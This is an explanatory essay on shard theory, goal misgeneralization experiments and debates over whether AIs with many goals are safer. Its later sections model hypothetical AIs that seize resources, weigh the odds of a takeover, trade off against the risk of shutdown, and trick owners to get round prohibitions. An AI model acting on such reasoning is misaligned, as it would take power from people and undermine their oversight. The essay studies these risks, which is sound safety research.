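The theory starts from people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2023), describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives friendship as an example, which fits the theory's four steps.

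1. *Reward strengthens whatever led to it.* You see a friend smile, and your brain's reward system responds. The thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, become more likely.
2. *The strengthened thoughts belong to a context.* They arose around your friend, so they tend to come back in similar company and not while you are filling in a tax form.
3. *Different rewards build different influences.* Food, praise and finished work each strengthen other thoughts in other contexts.
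4. *Influences compete when their contexts overlap.* If your friend calls an hour before a deadline, you feel drawn both to the friend and to the work.

In an artificial network, the policy-gradient update performs step 1. Suppose the delivery robot earns points at doorsteps and loses them whenever it bumps a pedestrian. It may learn one influence that moves it forward when a door comes into view, and another that stops it when somebody is close. If a person is standing in front of the door, both influences are active, and the stronger one determines what the robot does.

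An agent with one fixed goal changes its behaviour only when its beliefs or its options change. If shard theory is right, an agent's behaviour should also change with cues that make no difference to what it can achieve. For example, a robot that seeks doors might take more risks for a door it can see than for an equally close door around the corner. The agent should also keep several of the motives that were correlated with reward in training, instead of settling on one. An experimenter who finds one of these motives inside the network should be able to weaken it without affecting the others much.

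These predictions are hard to test because the theory doesn't define a shard precisely. In CHAI's summary, a shard is a contextual influence on decisions, which could be as simple as a reflex. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, allows for shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. These two kinds of shard would behave very differently in a new situation. Unless someone can identify the shards and measure their strength beforehand, almost any mixture of behaviour will seem to support the theory.

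ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, raises a separate doubt about the theory's account of people, which doesn't address top-down influences on learning in the brain. Existing beliefs may affect what a person learns from a reward, and could spread a value well beyond the context in which it arose.

### The cheese and the corner

The best-known experiment on these ideas uses a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned almost the same reward.

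In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They examined 5,239 runs in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In other runs it walked past the path to the cheese and headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

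Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach it when the cheese was farther from the corner or from the fork in the path, with the distance to the fork measured both in steps and in a straight line.

The effect of straight-line distance matters most for shard theory. These mazes have only one route between any two squares, so a mouse trying to reach cheese quickly should respond only to the number of steps. If cheese just behind a wall attracts it more than cheese that is the same number of steps away but further across the screen, then the sight of nearby cheese seems to activate the motive. But this effect is also the weakest part of the evidence. Predictions that left out the straight-line distance from the fork were still 81.7% accurate. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, this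 distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in a fourth. The rest of the pattern would also fit a single-quantity maximizer that values both cheese and corner and subtracts something for each step.

Mini and colleagues next looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these eleven grids with grids from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

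The researchers then edited just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. Setting one cell of channel 55 to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, even past real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability that the mouse would take each correct step towards it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking ten steps without a wrong turn is about 3%, though some targets worked much better than others. The mouse was hardest to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Real cheese attracted it more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

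The researchers could also alter the two motives separately. They recorded how the network's activity changed when a maze contained cheese, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was choosing where to go. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects. Adding the cheese pattern or subtracting the corner pattern did little.

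These results are good evidence that one network can pursue two different things, but weaker evidence against a single scale of value. Subtracting the cheese pattern usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it probably changed what the network detected rather than how much it valued cheese. A network that maximized a single quantity would also ignore cheese it couldn't detect.

### The agent that collected too many keys

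Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent always had a use for another key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In these mazes, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

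*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to separate the goal of valuing only chests from the goal of valuing keys as well. The two goals lead to similar behaviour when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves makes long detours to collect them. Training had favoured collecting keys only as a means of opening chests, but the agent kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped.

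It is less clear how many motives this agent has. It might have one drive for keys and another for chests, or it might maximize a single score that counts both. To find out, an experimenter could measure the longest detour it will make for a key and for a chest, and check whether the ratio between the two stays the same when the surroundings change.

Large models may not resemble these agents. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, no memory and five actions, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and can reason in words about a conflict between its motives. The agents' training was also unusually uniform. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was, and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. A model trained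 on varied tasks may therefore keep fewer accidental motives, though it also has many more tasks to acquire them from.

### Honesty and kindness in language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how language models balance honesty, kindness and self-presentation. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight phrases for the expert to say, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the answers with a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness:

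score = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation.

A phrase is informative if the baker could work out the real opinion from it, and kind if it suggests a high opinion. Self-presentation is how the speaker comes across, and its target is a number between 0 (caring only about being kind) and 1 (caring only about being informative). The higher a phrase's total score, the more likely the model is to pick it.

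Models that reasoned before answering had a target about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, so they presented themselves as more informative. Telling a model to make the listener feel good lowered the target sharply and reduced the weight on informativeness. People respond less strongly to such instructions, with a target of 0.49 when trying to be informative and 0.37 when trying to be kind.

Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs of open models, covering every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than either the feedback or the method did, so some of the balance between honesty and kindness was probably there before this stage of training began.

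A shard theorist would expect the formula's weights to depend on the prompt, but a model with the single goal of following instructions would also become kinder when told to be kind. The formula adds three weighted terms in every condition, so a good fit can't show whether the network contains three separate drives.

Other work finds that context matters. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the effect of prompt wording on a model's values to framing effects in people, whose expressed values depend on how a situation is described. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from several earlier studies that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them, for example with multiple-choice or open questions.

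There is therefore little direct evidence for shards in language models. None of this work identifies an influence inside a language model, shows which rewards strengthened it and which contexts activate it, and shows it competing with another influence. Even the maze experiment did only part of this.

### Can a single reward train everything?

The maze and key-collecting agents each learned from one reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that one reward is enough to produce every ability an intelligent agent needs. They hypothesized that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel that maximizes the food it eats needs to see, remember and plan, and a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness needs many of the same abilities. The reward is a *scalar*, a single number, though it can combine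 several objectives with different weights.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its only support is solutions that are consistent with it. If we can choose the reward after seeing an ability, we can always find one that the ability serves, just as we can always find a utility function that fits any behaviour.

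In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that one reward can produce learning and imitation, but doubt that it can account for abilities such as the full use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They would replace the single reward number with a *vector*, a list with a separate number for each objective.

One argument is that weighted sums can't express every reasonable trade-off. Suppose a company scores delivery routes from 0 to 10 for speed and for safety. The fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the cautious route scores 0 and 10, and a balanced route scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights make the balanced route win, even if it is the one the company wants.

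This is a problem for weighted sums, but other scalars can avoid it. If the reward is the lower of a route's two scores, the balanced route gets 4 and the others get 0. A harder case is a *lexicographic* preference, in which any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed. No single number can represent such a preference if safety and speed both vary continuously. In practice, developers measure both in finite steps, so a weighted sum can represent it if the weight on safety is large enough.

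Training often combines objectives into a weighted sum. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the quality of their answer plus 0.25 times their progress in finding relevant documents, with both measured from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore scores higher than a worthless one, whatever the progress. But an answer of quality 0.5 with full progress scores 0.75, which is higher than an answer of quality 0.7 with no progress.

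A better argument for vectors is that they help when priorities change. A robot that has learned separately how each route affects speed, safety and battery use can switch routes as soon as the company decides safety matters more. If it had seen only a total score for each route, it would have to learn again, because the total doesn't show how much safety contributed.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and relief from pain, and even salt intake depends on several signals in the body. They argue that pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait, could not share one reward signal. That seems too strong, since a single reward could be calculated from the body's current state, with more weight on urgent needs.

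The biological example also supports part of the view it is used against, because the critics accept that evolution produced all these drives while selecting only for reproductive success. One reward might therefore be enough to train an intelligent agent. But the dispute is mostly about selection, so we can't infer from either side's answer how many aims a trained network will have.

### Designs that keep drives separate

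Vamplew and colleagues expect an artificial general intelligence that maximizes a single reward to be much more likely to behave unsafely, so they think developers should use several rewards even if one would be enough. In a multi-objective design, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them only when it chooses an action. The rule for combining them might be a weighted sum, the lowest score, or "meet the safety standard first, then go as fast as possible". Developers can inspect this rule and change it without retraining the estimates.

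In *homeostatic* designs, each drive aims at a *set point*, as a thermostat does, and weakens as the agent approaches it. Hunger works roughly like this. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that food may be your goal while you are hungry, but your goals shift to other things once you have eaten.

In one simple version, the penalty is the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for the delivery robot's battery is 80%. Charging from 40% to 50% reduces the penalty by 700, from 1,600 to 900. Charging from 70% to 80% reduces it by only 100, and charging from 80% to 90% increases it by 100. A robot with a second drive to deliver parcels will therefore recharge when its battery is low and go back to work well before the battery is full.

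If this robot adds the penalties together and minimizes the total, it is a single-quantity maximizer, even though from outside it seems to pursue different goals at different times. Changing priorities alone therefore don't show that an agent lacks a fixed scale of value. A set point doesn't make the robot a satisficer either, since it may still put any amount of effort into making sure that the charge stays at 80%.

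### Do the drives feed one evaluation?

Any agent with several drives needs some way to settle conflicts between them. Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain does this with a single overall evaluation of how good a plan seems. In his view, many learned associations feed into that evaluation, and the person tends to act on plans that are rated well. If trained networks work the same way, their drives, or shards, might be only inputs to a maximizer.

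This objection is right that competing motives and a final score are compatible. But a final score doesn't imply a fixed goal. Suppose the robot gives every plan a score and always takes the highest, but the sight of a pedestrian changes how much speed counts. It maximizes a number at each moment, yet the numbers it uses at different moments don't come from one ranking of outcomes. It may abandon in the afternoon a plan that it scored highly in the morning, without having learned anything new about the plan. (Whether such an agent would eventually merge its drives into one stable goal is a further question.)

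Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting agent provides some evidence about whether networks have a final evaluation. It has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the end of the level. The critic learned to give its highest estimates near that wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest. So the two parts had learned different goals from the same reward. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because the critic in this kind of agent only helps to train the actor, while in his account of the brain the critic takes part in each decision.

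Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a possible critic in the language model Qwen3-8B, a direction in its internal activity that tracked how likely the model's current approach was to succeed. Raising the activity along this direction made the model persist with its approach to a mathematical problem, and lowering it made the model backtrack and try something else. Training the model to prefer a particular word also raised this activity when it used that word. But raising the activity on one of the options in the user's message didn't make the model pick that option more often. The direction seems to track confidence in what the model is already doing, so it is a poor candidate for where the model compares options.

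A more direct test is whether different conflicts between values depend on the same internal signal. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm when a user wants to knock down a wasp nest tonight. Another model judged how well each answer preserved each value. Che and Wu then gave every value a position on one shared axis in the network's activity, and used the distance between two positions to predict conflicts between pairs of values left out of the fitting.

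Across five models, average accuracy in distinguishing answers that broke the instructed priority from those that respected it was between 69% and 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the predicted directions shifted the balance between two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

The shared axis worked best when one of the two values was helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and less well for conflicts between protective values, such as fairness and privacy. It may therefore mostly represent a broad choice between doing what the user wants and protecting someone. This is some evidence that different conflicts share a mechanism, but it is far from showing that a single scale ranks every value. Che and Wu tested steering at only one layer of one model, and they say it would take further causal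 experiments to find the mechanism the model itself uses.

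## Whether having many goals changes the outcome

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a reason to think that a trained network with several competing drives is less dangerous than a network with only one. MIRI replied that the number of goals makes no difference.

Amodei was answering the argument that an AI trained on a huge variety of tasks will learn to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with most of them, and will go on seeking it in the real world. He objects that this assumes the model has one narrow goal and chooses its means purely by their results. According to him, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated and inherit many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human text they first learn to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas instead of installing a new goal. It can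 also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model need not derive every step from the end result. In a footnote, Amodei adds that the simple argument makes other assumptions too. He thinks noticing them should make us less worried about this particular story and more worried about behaviour nobody has predicted.

In MIRI's reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same results as one that wants only paperclips. The utility function of the AI with many goals might be 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks, and so on for a hundred terms that level off at different rates. He had already used "paperclip maximizer" for any AI whose goal is not very close to what people want.

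Yudkowsky's key premise is that none of the hundred terms stands for a future full of conscious beings who enjoy life and care about one another. He thinks a hundred uncontrolled terms would almost certainly leave this out, just as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are practically no more likely than one to write Shakespeare. Amodei's point about personas may answer this, because motives learned from human text are not random. Yudkowsky replies that training on human text could make humanlike values far more likely but still very unlikely. The two therefore disagree less about how many goals an AI has than about how much such training improves the odds.

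Mowshowitz defends Yudkowsky with two further claims. The first is that power helps with any goal it does not directly contradict, whether an agent has one goal or many. The exception is important because seizing power would contradict an AI's goal of keeping people in charge. The second claim is that in a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as a single goal.

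### Why a sum can end up serving one goal

Suppose an AI gets 2 points for each paperclip and 3 for each staple, and a staple takes twice as much wire as a paperclip. The wire for one staple could make two paperclips, which are worth 4 points instead of 3, so the AI makes only paperclips, just as it would if it didn't value staples at all.

Yudkowsky's terms level off, so his AI would not ignore 99 of its goals completely. To see what it might do instead, suppose an agent divides *R* units of resources between two goals. It gives *a* units to the first and *b* units to the second, and maximizes

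100 ln(1 + a) + 0.01b,

where ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more and more slowly. One more unit for the first goal adds about 100 / (1 + a) points, while one more unit for the second always adds 0.01. The agent therefore gives everything to the first goal until 100 / (1 + a) has fallen to 0.01, which happens when a is 9,999. After that, everything goes to the second.

With 10,000 units, the agent gives 9,999 to the first goal and 1 to the second. With 1,000,000 units, it still gives 9,999 to the first goal and gives the other 990,001, or about 99%, to the second. Only its budget has changed. An observer who had seen it only with 10,000 units would think it hardly cared about the second goal. How an AI behaves with few resources may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave with many.

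One commenter on the dispute concluded that, in general, if the terms level off at different rates, almost the whole universe goes to whichever levels off most slowly. If so, Yudkowsky can be right that the AI has a hundred goals, and Amodei's phrase about a single narrow goal can still describe what it does.

But some sums don't favour one goal in this way. If the agent maximized 100 ln(1 + a) + 300 ln(1 + b), it would give about a quarter of any large budget to the first goal and the rest to the second. If the first goal were human flourishing, this future would be very different from one in which people got 1%.

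### Other ways to combine two goals

Adding is only one way to combine goals. The table shows how an agent with 1,000,000 units would divide them under four rules.

| Rule | Units for the first goal | Units for the second goal | Units the agent leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize 100 ln(1 + a) + 0.01b | 9,999 | 990,001 | 0 |
| Keep a and b at set points of 5,000 each | 5,000 | 5,000 | 990,000 |
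| Maximize the smaller of a and b | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Maximize the sum in the first row, but never take the 900,000 units that belong to other people | 9,999 | 90,001 | 900,000 |

The agent with set points has all it wants after 10,000 units. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for a similar view of goals in general, in which achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximizing one.

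An agent that maximizes the smaller of two amounts, one for each of its goals, never neglects either goal, but it uses all the available resources. An agent can therefore balance its goals and still leave nothing for anyone else.

The prohibition in the last row removes some options and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Carlsmith compares such rules to filters in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action.

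Carlsmith sees two main ways for a prohibition to fail. The AI may find a harmful route that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an agent that may not take other people's units might trick the owners into giving them away. The prohibition may also carry too little weight. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea, because they might make an AI too cautious to be useful, but a prohibition with finite weight can be outweighed. Suppose the agent loses 10,000 points if it takes any units, however many it takes. Taking 900,000 units would add only 9,000 points for the second goal, so the agent leaves them alone. Taking 2,000,000 units would add 20,000 points, so the agent would take them despite the penalty. A rule that works while an AI has limited opportunities can therefore fail when it has larger ones.

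The table has no row for an agent whose drives take control in different contexts, because no fixed sum determines what it does. How it divides resources depends on what it encounters. Such an agent could still use up the whole million if it had two drives that each led it to take everything within reach while active. It might also waste resources by acting on one drive to undo what it did under the other, which is the kind of inconsistency that money pumps exploit.

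An agent whose only goal is to keep a at 5,000 leaves 995,000 units alone, more than any agent in the table. So Yudkowsky is right that we can infer little from the number of goals. But his claim that one goal or a hundred gives the same result holds only for some ways of combining them. Whether the combination can be satisfied matters much more than the number of goals.

### One insatiable goal among many

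The number of goals may still matter indirectly, but in the opposite direction from the one Amodei's critics usually take his essay to suggest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, which makes the whole mix impossible to satisfy. If each of a hundred goals independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the AI added its goals together, the other 99 could all be satisfied and all remaining resources would go to the hundredth.

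Carlsmith replies that he sees no strong argument in the book that an AI will have many different strange motives. Some people worry instead about an AI that cares only about something like reward. He also argues that an insatiable desire gives an AI some reason to take over the world, but perhaps not enough, because the AI may be averse to the methods required or may fear what happens if it fails.

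For the agent that adds its goals, this can depend heavily on the numbers. Suppose it safely owns 10,000 units, worth about 921 points to it. It could try to seize the full million, worth about 10,821 points, but if it failed it would have nothing and score 0. If no prohibition applies, it should try when its chance of success is above 921 / 10,821, or about 8.5%.

If the second goal instead stops adding points after 5,000 units, an agent with a million units would give the other 995,000 to the first goal, where they add very little, for a total of about 1,431. It would then need a chance of success above 64%. Both versions of the agent would use all million units if they had them, but the version with the capped goal has much less reason to fight for them.

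If success were certain, both would try. Carlsmith believes that Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume something close to this, an AI so dominant that it would lose nothing by taking over. He thinks the assumption is especially doubtful for AIs of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make later systems safe. He accepts that if an AI could take over easily and in many ways, even a little ambition might be enough to make it try.

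### Never quite sure of having enough

Yudkowsky and Soares also raise an objection that applies to set points, which is that an AI that already has what it wants could use more matter and energy to get it "a little more reliably". Cohen's agent does this when it keeps adding protection to a camera that already shows a perfect score.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if it really has 5,000 units and 0 otherwise. It counts them and puts the chance of a mistake at 1%. Another 1,000 units would buy equipment for a recount that halves this chance, and the next 1,000 would halve it again. If the agent gives up nothing it cares about to get the equipment, each recount raises its expected score a little, so it will turn everything it can get into counting equipment.

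The result changes if acquiring more is risky. Suppose each purchase brings a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will shut the agent down, leaving it with a score of 0. The first six purchases are still worthwhile, but a seventh would reduce the chance of a mistake by only about 0.8 in 10,000, which is less than the added risk of shutdown. The agent therefore stops after using 6,000 extra units.

Whether a set point limits a maximizer therefore depends on what it would have to give up to become more certain, and a very capable agent might have to give up very little. A thermostat's reading can also be wrong, but the thermostat never acquires a second thermometer, because it responds to the reading it has and doesn't plan to make it more accurate. A satisficer wouldn't seek more certainty either, though it would be easier to fool.

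### Are small errors in values disastrous?

The dispute about the number of goals is connected to Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is *fragile*, meaning that if an AI's values differ even slightly from ours, a future that it optimizes will contain almost nothing we value. In one of his examples, which Carlsmith discusses in a 2024 essay, a powerful AI shares all our values except our dislike of boredom. It might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. Grace has objected that the slight differences in Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ones.

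Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument. Among the options people usually face, a slightly wrong measure of value mostly agrees with the right one. A very powerful optimizer searches a much larger range of options, where the two measures may stop agreeing. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure would then be no better for us than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it needs an explanation of when and why the two measures stop agreeing.

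*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a mathematical model in which it does break down. A person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The person always prefers more of every feature, and more of any included feature always raises the robot's score. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features.

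Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose no feature can fall below 0, and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the robot gradually shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the two features in its objective, and keeps each pair equal, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four features are at 5. Up to that point, the designers would be right to think the robot was helping. But the robot can still raise its own score, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about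 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot's objective omits some features and the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

How bad this is for people depends on how low the omitted features can go. A second theorem gives the condition under which the total is sure to fall below any given level if an omitted feature's minimum is low enough. The condition is that, for every level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this rules out a world where endless gains in one feature make up for endless losses in another.

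The theorems apply whether the robot's objective includes two features out of four or 99 out of 100, which supports Yudkowsky's view that adding goals doesn't help if an important one is missing. But they assume that more of any feature in the objective always increases the robot's score. If the robot had set points of 5 for revenue and engagement, it could have stopped when the total was 20, with no reason to reduce diversity and well-being any further.

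Leaving something out is also a different error from giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the robot's objective includes all four features but counts revenue double. It chooses about 7.6 for revenue and 3.8 for each of the others, for a total of 18.9 out of a possible 20. The loss is small because of how resources limit the features. If the robot could exchange features one for one, it would put everything into revenue. The damage from a small error therefore depends on what kind of error it is and what trade-offs the AI faces.

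Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people change the objective at regular intervals as they see where resources are going. They prove that, in theory, this can produce value for people even if the robot behaves in the worst way its current objective allows. In practice, the robot would also have to let people make the changes.

### Fragility between people, and fragile obedience

If the general argument for fragility works for any small difference in values, it should work for differences between people. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith points out that some of his friends like the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each consider the other's ideal universe a waste. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the argument is wrong, since AIs may differ from people far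 more than people differ from one another. But anyone who trusts other people with the future has to explain why differences between people are less dangerous than differences between people and AIs.

A possible explanation is that people's desires for themselves and their families level off once they have enough, leaving room for more impartial values. Carlsmith then asks whether developers could make an AI's values level off too. The examples with two goals suggest that this would help only if all of them did, since the AI could still devote the remaining resources to any value that didn't.

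In the later essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an AI which optimized the distant future extremely hard would need values that were exactly right, or that at least gave real weight to something exactly right. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and rejects opportunities to seize power. He expects that such an AI could have more errors in its motives and still be safe.

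Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI might still refuse every lie that would help it gain power. He compares this to an image classifier, which can recognize most new photographs of cats even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. The difference would matter more if we searched for the most cat-like image possible, because the search would favor any image that the classifier mistakenly scored too high. Carlsmith says he has seen no argument that slightly different standards for choosing actions would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

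This is a good reason not to assume that every imperfect motive is dangerous. But it is less reassuring if schmonesty has to restrain an AI that is trying hard to achieve something else. Such an AI has a reason to look for cases where schmonesty permits a lie, so the classifier comparison no longer fits. Carlsmith concedes that small errors in a restraining motive are a serious problem here. He is more optimistic about an AI that pursues distant outcomes only because it was told to, since a fault in its desire to follow instructions might also weaken its pursuit of those outcomes.

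Yudkowsky now relies less on the fragility thesis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the 2025 book doesn't press it because present methods are too crude to produce an AI that shares all our values except one or two. He instead expects an AI whose values look roughly right in training but are best satisfied, outside training, by something far from what its developers hoped for.

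### Do drives merge as AIs become more capable?

Mowshowitz accepts that thinking of present AIs as psychologically complex is useful. But he describes this complexity as a way of coping with limitations, and expects it to disappear as the limitations do. His evidence is that people come closer to acting optimally when they become very advanced in a narrow field. In a related passage quoted by Carlsmith, Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be a mess without any clearly separate goal, and that their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions.

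Some evidence fits this prediction. Amodei himself writes that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single scale fits the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones.

But neither finding shows that all of a model's drives are merging. A chess grandmaster may think only about winning during a game and still go home to a family afterwards. Likewise, a model that works consistently on one user's program for a week may work just as consistently toward a different end for the next user. Carlsmith expects that commercial pressure will mostly favour AIs of this kind, which pursue long-term results when instructed to, with different copies receiving different instructions. He also doubts that inconsistency does enough harm to force a change. He suggests that going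 to the gym or learning to speak in public often helps a person succeed more than removing every inconsistency from their preferences.

Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further and argues that intelligence requires many values. He starts from what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

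1. These mechanisms evolved at different times and respond to different things in different contexts, so no single utility function can replace them.
2. They hold one another in check. An extreme action that one of them favours will usually offend another.
3. They also tell the animal what to ignore. An agent guided only by one overriding goal would have to work out how every possible event might affect that goal, and the number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer. (Heylighen calls this the *frame problem*.)
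4. Greater intelligence will therefore not remove the conflict between values, because it depends on having many of them.

To illustrate the third step, Heylighen imagines a paperclip maximizer that tries to eliminate every obstacle to its plans. Those obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and rust. The solutions also interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust. He concludes that even an AI obsessed with one goal could not carry out the plans that people fear.

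The third step is the weakest. No agent can examine every possibility, but a single-quantity maximizer only has to choose the option it expects to score highest among those it considers. AlphaGo uses learned estimates to narrow its search, and it still plays only to win. An AI could use thousands of rules of thumb to find good plans without valuing any of the rules for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer also doesn't have to eliminate every obstacle to be dangerous.

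The first step needs better evidence too. Heylighen's example is an animal that hears a twig crack, becomes afraid and switches from approaching to escaping. An agent with one fixed scale might make the same switch, because the sound is evidence that a predator is near.

The second step is more persuasive. If every measure of success is unreliable somewhere, an agent that uses several is less likely to follow one of them to a disastrous extreme. This gives developers a reason to build AIs with several values, and training may preserve those values for the same reason. The argument doesn't show that an AI able to redesign itself would keep them, since the AI would judge the redesign by the values it had at the time.

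Even if Mowshowitz is right that an AI's drives merge into one scale, it could still be a scale that the AI can satisfy. The agent with two set points might minimize the sum of its two penalties, and it would still leave 990,000 units alone. Merging is more dangerous in an agent that has relied on prohibitions. If a rule that used to exclude theft becomes one more term in a sum, with a finite weight, the AI will steal when the gain is large enough to outweigh that term.

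## Power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

An AI that will break a rule against theft when the gain is large enough is dangerous only if it has something to gain from theft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that it nearly always would. His thesis, known as instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire more resources, whatever they ultimately want, because these things would help with a wide range of goals. Later writers often state the thesis in terms of power, because each of these things adds to an agent's ability to get what it wants.

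### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together.

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power.
3. They will pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The claim that power is useful is about goals taken one at a time, but an agent may have several goals at once. It may decline power that it would find useful because the means of getting it conflict with some of its goals, as in Thorstad's bank robbery example.

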